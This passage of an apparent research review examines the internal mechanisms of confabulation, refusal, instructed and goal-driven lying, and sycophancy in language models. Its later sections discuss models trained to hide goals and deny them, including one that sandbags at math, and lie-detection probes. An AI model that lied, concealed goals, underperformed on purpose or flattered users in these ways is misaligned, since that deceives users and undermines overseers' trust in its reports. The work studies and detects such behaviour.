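Interventions showed that the known-entity and unknown-entity features, which both act as recognition signals, influence the output. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Editing the weights so the model could no longer write this feature into its activations made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown instead of declining to answer.

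Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which only continues text and was not trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to the new behavior of declining.

Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name also reduced attention from the last token position to that name, particularly in the heads that extract attributes. An unfamiliar name can therefore weaken the second step of recall as well as make the model more likely to decline to answer.

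The added patterns were about twice the size of the model's normal activations at those layers. Such a large addition shows that the model can respond to the signal, but gives a poor estimate of how much it does so in ordinary use. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A model can also recognize an entity without knowing the fact it is asked for. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a feature that predicts wrong answers, using only questions the model had attempted. The best one in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active where something was undisclosed or undecided, such as in a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". So the model represents some uncertainty about particular answers, but this feature predicts its errors only modestly well.

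### Declining by default, or answering by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, recognizing a familiar entity turns off a default refusal. Features that promote "I can't answer" become active for almost any user question. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities and known answers suppress these refusal features, and the model answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppresses them and the model declines to answer. Artificially boosting the known-answer features makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

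The model can then confabulate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. Like the associated errors above, the answer comes from the right field and probably depends on what the model knows about Karpathy.

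This account is incomplete even for Haiku. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

Other models seem to have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied the choice between answering and declining in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The questions came from ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 296 cover facts from before the models' training cutoff (143 well-known and 153 obscure), and 488 cover facts from after it.

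The obscure facts solve a problem with earlier tests, which often compared easy questions about old facts with questions about recent ones. A probe in such a test can seem to detect ignorance when it has only learned to detect mentions of 2025. An obscure question about an older event, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, doesn't contain that clue.

Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 were about events after its training cutoff. The model got two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong and declined none of them. It therefore seems to decline when a question looks recent, and otherwise to answer whether or not it has the fact.

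Kazei trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced a word, to predict whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. To find out whether a probe was reading anything beyond the question, Kazei compared it with four classifiers that never saw the activations:

- one used the words of the question;
- one used numerical properties of the text, such as its length and the year it mentions;
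- one added the subject area;
- one also added whether the item was well known, obscure or recent.

The probe beat the most accurate of the four baselines by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen and by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, within the variation between test runs. Qwen and Gemma therefore carry information about the coming refusal that the question alone does not provide.

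The probe was much worse at predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct. It beat the best of the four classifiers by at most 3 points, and did worse than that classifier on obscure facts. A probe that predicts correctness with 80% or 90% accuracy may therefore be relying mostly on the question's wording.

Llama is an exception. On two other trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, its correctness probe had margins of 24.9 and 21.3 points, which mostly remained when Kazei left out refusals. The larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the gap. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that taught the model to decline questions it would confidently get wrong. Splitting Llama's errors by the method of Cheang and colleagues would be useful, because a probe that detects failed recall will also predict correctness well if most errors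 are unassociated.

### What steering a refusal changes

Kazei next pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. With a push slightly smaller than the activation itself, 97% of the responses began the way Qwen's refusals usually do, with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30% were refusals. In the rest, Qwen gave the cautious opening and then answered anyway.

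Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, also led it to refuse about a third of the time. The intervention therefore seems to control how the response begins, and the rest seems to follow from those opening words. In Gemma, an intervention many times larger than normal turned 87% of wrong answers into full refusals, while interventions no larger than the activation itself turned 30% to 40% into full refusals.

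The opposite push made Qwen attempt questions that it had declined, and 77% of the responses were then wrong. So Qwen mostly could not have answered those questions correctly. The same push left 93% of a set of correct answers correct. Whether Qwen attempts an answer is largely separate from whether it has the fact.

Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marks confabulation. Kazei found a clear feature for refusals, which was active on every refusal. Adding it changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening in all 30 cases tested. Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and answer formatting.

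Kazei concludes that Qwen confabulates by running its ordinary answering process without the fact. That fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, who found unassociated errors easy to detect because the model's activations contained so little information about the subject. The activations at the last word were similar across prompts because they mostly reflected the prompt's wording. A detector can work by picking up this lack of information, even if the network has no pattern that represents "I am making this up".

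Such a pattern may still exist despite the failed search. The dictionary accounted for only about half of the variation in the activations and covered a single layer, and Kazei searched it for just one small model. ConfabQA's answer key is also imperfect. An automated check of the 400 unverified recent items flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous. These flaws matter less for the refusal results, because a mistake in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong but can't cause an answer to be counted as a refusal.

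Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined only about a third of them, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. This suggests that developers determine during later training whether a model declines by default, and that a finding about why one model confabulates may not apply to another.

### A probe with a third answer

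Most truth probes have only two possible outputs, true and false, so they have no suitable label for statements the model knows nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added a third label, *neither*, for statements where a model's stored knowledge supports neither the claim nor its negation.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements that no model could have learned about, so they made up names. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" have no truth value for a model that was never trained on these words. They combined such statements with real ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

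Their method trains three probes, each of which separates one label from the other two, and converts the three scores into probabilities. It also considers every token instead of only the last one, since "The city of Riga is in" can't be true or false until the country appears. For comparison, they added a statistical rule to three standard true/false probes so the probes could abstain when true and false were both plausible or both implausible.

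Even with that option, the true/false probes often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false. The three-way probe was more accurate and generalized better to subjects outside its training data. Asking the models directly was a poor substitute because they tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

Mistaking ignorance for lying is a serious problem for any lie detector that relies on a true/false probe. If a model invents a birthplace for Brenda Johnston and the probe's score happens to fall on the false side, the detector will report that the model said something it represents as false, even though the model had no information either way. A third label for such cases would let researchers remove them before counting lies.

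Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for truth and falsehood are not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false". The two directions had an effective dimension of 1.93. Exact opposites would lie along one line and have an effective dimension of 1, while two independent directions would have an effective dimension of 2.

It is less clear what the *neither* probe detects. Because the names in those statements are invented, the probe could do well by detecting only whether the model recognizes a name. A harder test would use a familiar subject and a missing fact, as in the Karpathy question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases. They showed that pushing activations along the "true" direction raises the probability of correct completions more than that of random ones,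 but they did not run this test on the *neither* direction. So there is evidence that models have the third signal, but not yet that it affects their output.

### Why training rewards guessing

Models often answer questions even when they carry signals that they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what training rewards. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

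Their argument about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, turns on a simpler task. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, and use the language model to sort them. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

*error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ*

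The error rate is the chance that the model generates a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from adding up probabilities. Let *q* be the share of false statements that pass. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least *q* of what the model generates. Let *m* be the share of valid text that fails to pass. A calibrated model assigns the failing statements a total probability of *m*. At most |V|/|E| of that can belong to valid statements, which is very little when false statements far outnumber valid ones, so the rest belongs to false statements. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate of about *q + m*, twice the sorting error on the equal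 mix, which is *(q + m)/2*.

A model cannot sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This agrees well with Cheang and colleagues' finding that 94% of answers about the least popular subjects were unassociated errors.

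The proof does not show that false answers are inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes an error, though it is badly calibrated as an imitation of human text. Developers can also move a model away from pure imitation in later training, but Kalai and colleagues think the way the field grades models discourages this.

Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average by answering, so guessing scores better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

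*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The paper recommends building this scoring into the leading benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

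The argument about grading gives a reason why a developer who wants high scores would build a model that guesses, but it does not establish that this incentive caused any particular model's guesses. Some developers clearly train against guessing. The makers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, for example, included training examples in which the model declines to answer.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that does penalize wrong answers. When the test launched, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 30,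 its rate is 25%.

The rate varies widely between models. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The change of questions makes the comparison with older models inexact, but it can hardly explain a drop from 91% to 4%.

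These are often called guessing rates, though the test can't distinguish a guess from an honest error. The rate is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost always declined when it could not answer correctly.

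## Saying what the model represents as false

A model can confabulate by running its ordinary answering process without the fact. Lying about the capital of Australia takes more steps. The model must retrieve Canberra, or at least register which answer to avoid. It must also find a substitute that a listener might believe, in practice another large city, and make that city more probable than Canberra, although training strongly favored the true answer.

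Whether a false answer proves that the model retrieved the truth depends on the question. On a true/false question, a model that ignores the truth is right about half the time. If it is wrong 95% of the time, it must be working out the correct answer and reversing it. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used this argument in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. With their best lying prompts, LLaMA-2-70b-chat's accuracy on easy true/false statements was often below 5%, compared with 95% or more with honest prompts.

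Some models don't pass this test. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models to assess statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, but Gemma 2 2B's fell only to 49%. A model that answered "False" to everything would score about the same as Gemma, so Gemma's wrong answers are no evidence of lying.

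On an open question, however, a model can be wrong nearly every time without retrieving the right answer. If asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it could name a random Australian city. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it retrieved Canberra first.

### How the lie forms before the answer begins

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct open questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, with and without an instruction such as "Tell a lie or deceive the user". They read the activations with the *logit lens*, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a prediction of the next word.

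When the model was instructed to lie, its late layers strongly favored "Canberra" at the question mark, so it had retrieved the fact before lying.

Chat software inserts a few fixed formatting tokens between the question and the answer to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At one of these tokens, the lens produced several wrong cities, including New York, Sydney and Perth, with less confidence. At the last token before the answer, it produced "Melbourne".

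Huan and colleagues call this "rehearsal", but the model also predicts its answer early when it is telling the truth. What distinguishes the lying runs is that the early predictions at the formatting tokens are false. The lens also can't establish that later layers use these predictions, so Huan and colleagues disabled parts of the network and measured how well the model still lied, averaging over 200 prompts:

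- **Processing at the formatting tokens.** Each layer contains an MLP, a component that processes every token position separately. Turning off the MLPs at the formatting tokens, five layers at a time, damaged lying most in layers 1 to 15, and the model often told the truth instead.
- **Access to the subject.** Stopping the formatting tokens from attending to "Australia" disrupted lying around layer 10.
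- **Access to the instruction.** Stopping them from attending to words such as "lie" disrupted it around layers 11 and 12.
- **Reading the result.** Turning off attention at the last token disrupted lying around layer 13.

This suggests that the network combines the subject and the instruction at the formatting tokens, then moves the result to the last token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, mostly in layers 13 to 23.

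Turning off the same components had little effect when the model answered truthfully. Huan and colleagues conclude that the formatting tokens serve as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But the truthful prompts were plain questions, which don't require the model to combine a subject with an unusual instruction. Asking for the country's second-largest city would be a fairer control, because the model would still have to pass over the most obvious city, but its answer would be true. If that answer also depended on the formatting tokens, the scratchpad would serve unusual instructions in general.

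### Removing a few attention heads

Huan and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that contribute most to lying. They turned off the head whose loss reduced lying the most, then, with that head still off, the head whose loss reduced it the most, and so on. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

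After the researchers turned off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, telling it to lie produced wrong answers only about as often as asking it plain questions did. They call the rate for plain questions the hallucination rate, but it covers every wrong answer, including honest errors.

Turning off heads can't supply a missing fact, so if the model answers "Canberra" once they are off, the fact must have been available elsewhere in the network during the lie. This is better evidence than a probe's score because the fact then determines the output. The effect also appeared in longer answers. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it described the founder of Amazon.

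The role of the 12 heads is less clear. They might suppress the true answer, or only carry the instruction to lie, in which case the model without them would respond as if it had never been told to lie. Huan and colleagues did not test whether the same heads contribute to sycophancy.

Campbell and colleagues had earlier localized lying in a larger model, LLaMA-2-70b-chat, using a different intervention. They ran the model on the same statement with an honest prompt and a lying prompt, and copied activations from the honest run into the lying one. Copying the activations of 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%, compared with 96% for the honest prompt. All 46 heads were in layers 19 to 23. On statements about inventions, copying the same heads raised accuracy only from 20% to 40%.

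When Campbell and colleagues copied the activations at only the last token, accuracy on scientific facts was 9%, compared with the 83% they got by copying them at the last 25 tokens. So in this model, too, much of the relevant processing happens before the final token.

Unlike turning heads off, copying activations from the honest run may have carried the correct answer into the lying run, because both runs processed the same statement. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that what they changed could be a signal for truth, for the intention to lie or for the answer word.

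Huan and colleagues also plotted activations from correct answers, mistakes and lies, and the mistakes were generally closer to the correct answers than the lies were. This fits the idea that mistakes come from the ordinary answering process. But the correct answers and the mistakes both came from honest prompts, while the lies came from prompts that asked for lies, and that difference alone could separate the lies from the other answers. Some of the prompts for lies supplied the falsehood, as in "Tell me that Paris is the capital of Germany".

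### When the truth signal reverses

Campbell and colleagues trained truth probes on the activations of individual heads under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying prompt. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracies down to 10%. A probe that is wrong 90% of the time on a two-way question still detects a strong signal, but with the sign reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true, then negates the estimate around layers 19 to 23.

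Such a reversal seems to threaten the claim that a lying model still holds the truth. Whether it does depends on what the probe was reading, and testing an honestly trained probe on lies helps to find out:

| Accuracy of the probe on lies | What the pattern probably follows |
|---|---|
| Near 100% | The truth, whatever the model is about to answer |
| Near 50% | Neither the truth nor the answer, at least in the form the probe learned |
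| Near 0% | The answer the model is about to give |

On this reading, the early layers of LLaMA-2-70b-chat carry a truth signal that survives the instruction to lie, and the late layers carry the planned answer. The two match under honest prompts, so a probe trained only on honest answers can't distinguish them. The reversal shows that a truth probe in a late layer will label a lie as true, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the truth signal.

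Long and colleagues make a stronger claim, but their test is weaker. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that could predict whether the model would output "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. They infer that the model still carries the factual signal when it lies, and that lying happens late, when the model selects the output word.

That doesn't follow, because a successful lie on a true/false question is the opposite of the truth. A researcher can therefore work out the truth from any activation that predicts the output, even if the network has kept only the planned answer. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each instruction, so good scores under all three don't show that the probes relied on the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues' transfer test addresses this directly.

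Open questions are more informative. The answer "Melbourne" doesn't imply that the correct answer is Canberra, so finding Canberra in the activations of a model that is about to say Melbourne is evidence that the model represents both. Huan and colleagues found Canberra at the question mark, which later tokens can still attend to. They did not test whether Canberra is also represented at the last token once the model has selected Melbourne.

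Using sparse autoencoders, Long and colleagues found that deceptive instructions changed Llama's features sharply between layers 10 and 16, while honest and neutral instructions produced nearly identical features. One feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, and another in layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive one.

Long and colleagues interpret these switches as a reorientation of the model's truth representation. But they chose the features by comparing averages over true and false statements together, so the features may only reflect which instruction the model received. A feature that responds to the word "dishonest" in the prompt would behave the same way. They also ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether these features affect the answer.

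### Lies told for a goal

A model instructed to lie does not have to decide whether to lie. If a travel agency tells an assistant only to sell tours of Sydney, and the assistant falsely claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it must somehow have got from the goal of selling tours to that claim. Evidence about instructed lies may not apply to this extra step.

It is also harder to show that such a falsehood is a lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent.

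Shkolnikov's test compares falsely denying a trade, which protects the profit, with falsely confessing to one, which gains nothing. If a model favors the false report only when it protects the profit, that benefit probably contributes to the choice. If it favors the false report in both cases, something else explains the falsehoods. The comparison should use the probabilities the model assigns to the true and false reports, because random sampling sometimes selects a false word even when the model strongly favors the true one.

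Shkolnikov tested two families of open models and found behavior that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it seemed to imply. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer, so at least some of these falsehoods depend on how useful they are.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and "spontaneous" deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a relevant fact and a question about that fact, so the model always had access to the correct answer. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

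Luikham trained probes in each setting to separate honest from deceptive responses, then tested them in both settings. The table gives the best probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracies on honest and on deceptive responses.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 93% |

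The settings clearly share something, but a probe trained on spontaneous deception transfers better than one trained on instructed deception. One likely reason is that the instructed examples are too easy. Their honest and deceptive prompts contain different instructions, so a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, which it can't do with the spontaneous examples. Luikham suggests a similar reason and adds that spontaneous deception may leave a subtler trace, which would require a probe to learn more general features.

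Transfer was much worse when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly labeled over 99% of honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Guessing among the three labels would average 33%. The type of deception matters because an omission isn't a knowing misreport. Without intervention, the spontaneous prompts produced many omissions but few fabrications, so there is less evidence about spontaneous lies than the two-way results suggest.

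Luikham also computed a direction for each setting by subtracting the average activation for honest responses from the average for deceptive ones, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. Directions from one setting changed behavior in the other. On the judge's 0-to-100 scale, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, raising the score from 50 to 88, while the instructed direction raised it to 76.

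In the few scenarios where the model had fabricated something without being told to, subtracting the instructed deception direction made 97% of the responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest. The deception directions therefore had a much larger effect than random ones, although almost any disturbance was enough to remove over a third of these fabrications.

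Directions computed from the last token of the prompt, just before the response, steered the model best, even though a probe for spontaneous deception at that token was barely better than chance, at 53%. As in the experiments on refusals, the pattern added to steer the model may be much stronger than anything the network normally produces.

For the same reason, successful steering across settings is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Over the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At the last prompt token, the similarity was at most 0.05. Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35, slightly above the layers used for steering, but they suggest that steering along either of two nearly unrelated directions can make a model deceive.

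Huan and colleagues took a direction derived from instructed lies and tested it in a setting where the model had a goal. The model played a salesperson talking to a buyer for three rounds. Using the direction to steer it towards honesty gave a better trade-off between honesty and sales than changing its prompt did. This adds to the evidence that the two settings overlap, though the direction may just make the model more forthcoming in general.

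### The same denial from two models

In all these comparisons, lies and honest answers differ in their wording or in the prompts that produced them. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it and is therefore lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the true denials.

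Identical denials have the same topic, tone and length, so a detector that uses only the text must give them the same score and can't exceed an AUROC of 0.5. If the probe separates them, the difference must come from the models' activations. The transcripts matched in structure, though not necessarily word for word, and that match still rules out most of the shortcuts available to other lie detectors.

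The two models may also differ internally in ways unrelated to lying. Both started from Qwen3.6-27B, but further training gave them different weights, which could shift a probe's scores for reasons unrelated to the truth. The lying model was also trained to deny this particular goal, so the probe might respond to a trained denial. This is less likely because the probe learned from 163,016 other transcripts, none of which concerned these hidden goals and nearly all of which were about falsehoods that contradict the conversation.

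In a further experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same weights in both conditions. They trained a model to promote Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, only when one line of the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. On questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. It denied to both groups that it had this goal.

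They compared these denials with the model's honest denials of goals it had never had. For enterprise users, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997. The model's denials to free users were true in the sense that the goal was inactive. For these, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of them at a threshold that caught 94% of the lies. So the probe mostly follows whether the goal is active. But an AUROC of 0.745 is well above chance, so something else about the Bird Labs denials, perhaps the subject or the training, also raises the probe's score.

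Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the probe to these transcripts after the models had produced them. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. A high score therefore shows that the model carries the information when it processes its earlier denial, but does not establish whether the information helped produce that denial. The models' reasoning provides some evidence that it did, because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning had revealed the goal. In one example, the model wrote that it had a hidden goal and must not reveal it, then denied having one.

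The information also affects what the models are likely to output next. Across eight models with hidden goals, the relative probability of answering "No" to the question about truthfulness separated lies from honest denials with a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's.

Cooney and colleagues made seven of the eight models, and their probe had reached a median AUROC of only 0.75 on them. A poor result from one probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored only 0.63 on the most difficult case, a model trained to do badly at math in English and deny it. That model may not have believed it was underperforming, which is the general worry Cooney and colleagues raise about such models.

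When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the model's own poor math earlier in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal. But the example also adds evidence against the denial to the transcript, so the higher score doesn't establish what the model believed without the example.

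## Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A model that agrees with a user about Sydney has no instruction to lie and no hidden goal to protect. Only the user's opinion favors the false answer. If the same model answers Canberra when nobody suggests another city, the opinion could have changed its answer in three ways:

- **Updating.** The user's statement changes what the model computes as true. The model now represents Sydney as the capital and its answer matches, so this is not a knowing misreport.
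- **Overriding.** The model still represents the user's claim as false, but a tendency to agree outweighs this. This is a knowing misreport.
- **Echoing.** The model repeats the user's answer without the truth playing any part, and would have repeated Perth or Canberra just as readily. This is indifference to truth.

The model's answer conflicts with its neutral answer in all three cases, but the accounts make different predictions about the network:

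| | Updating | Overriding | Echoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers, before an answer forms | Truth signal for the user's claim moves towards "true" | Truth signal stays at "false" | Truth signal may do either |
| Late layers | Favor the user's answer, which now counts as true | Favor the user's answer despite the truth signal | Copy the user's answer |
| Pushing the truth signal towards "false" | Restores the correct answer | Restores it if the push is strong enough | Changes nothing |
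| Agreement should rise with | Better evidence for the claim | More pressure to agree | Neither evidence nor the model's own uncertainty |

A truth probe can detect updating, but it may not distinguish overriding from echoing, because a model that echoes may also represent the claim as false. Telling those two apart requires intervening on the truth signal.

### Where the user's opinion takes over

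Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layers where a user's opinion takes effect. They tested seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

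These rates overstate how often a model gave up an answer it knew, because Wang and colleagues did not limit the test to questions each model could answer. A model guessing at random among four options would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

They then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they computed a score for each option *x*:

*score(x) = (l(x) − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)*

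Here *l(x)* is the raw value the lens gives that option, so the highest-ranked option scores 1 and the lowest-ranked scores 0. Without an opinion in the prompt, Llama began to favor the correct option around layers 16 to 19. With an opinion, it favored the user's option instead, which was clearly ahead by about layer 19. In Qwen the change came around layer 22. The correct option never had a strong lead before the change.

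This counts against a simple version of overriding, in which the network settles on the correct letter and a last step replaces it. It doesn't rule out other versions, because the lens shows only which letter the network favors. The network could represent the content of option B as false before it favors any letter.

To test cause and effect, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. Inserting the activation from the plain run cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised its agreement on plain questions to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen, where the activation is almost the output, so the swap mostly replaces one finished answer with another. That would work under all three accounts, so changing only the truth signal in a middle layer would have been a better test.

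In some prompts, Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. If models treat an opinion as evidence, they should agree more with an expert. Wang and colleagues report that claimed expertise changed any model's agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, but their detailed results include one larger change, a rise from 51% to 58% in Pythia 6.9B.

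Changing "I believe" to "they believe" mattered more, lowering agreement by 13.6 points on average. Llama agreed with a beginner's opinion 49% of the time when it was stated in the first person and 24% of the time when it was stated in the third person. Updating on evidence doesn't easily explain this, since the opinion and the stated expertise are the same in both prompts.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the four instruction-tuned models agreed with experts 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners when prompts used "they believe", but no more often when prompts used "I believe". So these models can use information about expertise, but seem not to when users describe themselves. These results count against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that expertise has no effect because models do not represent it. They based that conclusion on activations from the same very late layers, where the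 three levels of expertise overlapped.

These experiments make it unlikely that updating on evidence is the whole explanation in these models, but they do not conclusively rule out any of the three accounts. Overriding and echoing remain equally possible.

### The user as one source among several

In newer models, there is better evidence that sycophancy comes from updating on what the user says. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that each model answered correctly, added a claim in favor of a wrong option, and varied the claim's source.

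The models followed a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. An unsupported claim still influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

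If a model agrees to please the user, it should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and found little difference in how much they agreed. This doesn't settle the question, because the prompt in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may already have removed much of the reason to please anybody.

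A model that tends to follow users also tends to accept good corrections. In a further test, half the claims were correct and addressed questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it is also much less likely to change its answer for a good reason.

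Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights in open models that support sycophancy, and set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also responded less to corrections from reliable sources.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar overlap in four open models. The models relied on many of the same neurons and attention heads when they dropped a correct answer after a user merely objected and when they corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist objections on one set of fact-checking questions reduced unsupported changes by 33 points but also reduced justified corrections by about 50.

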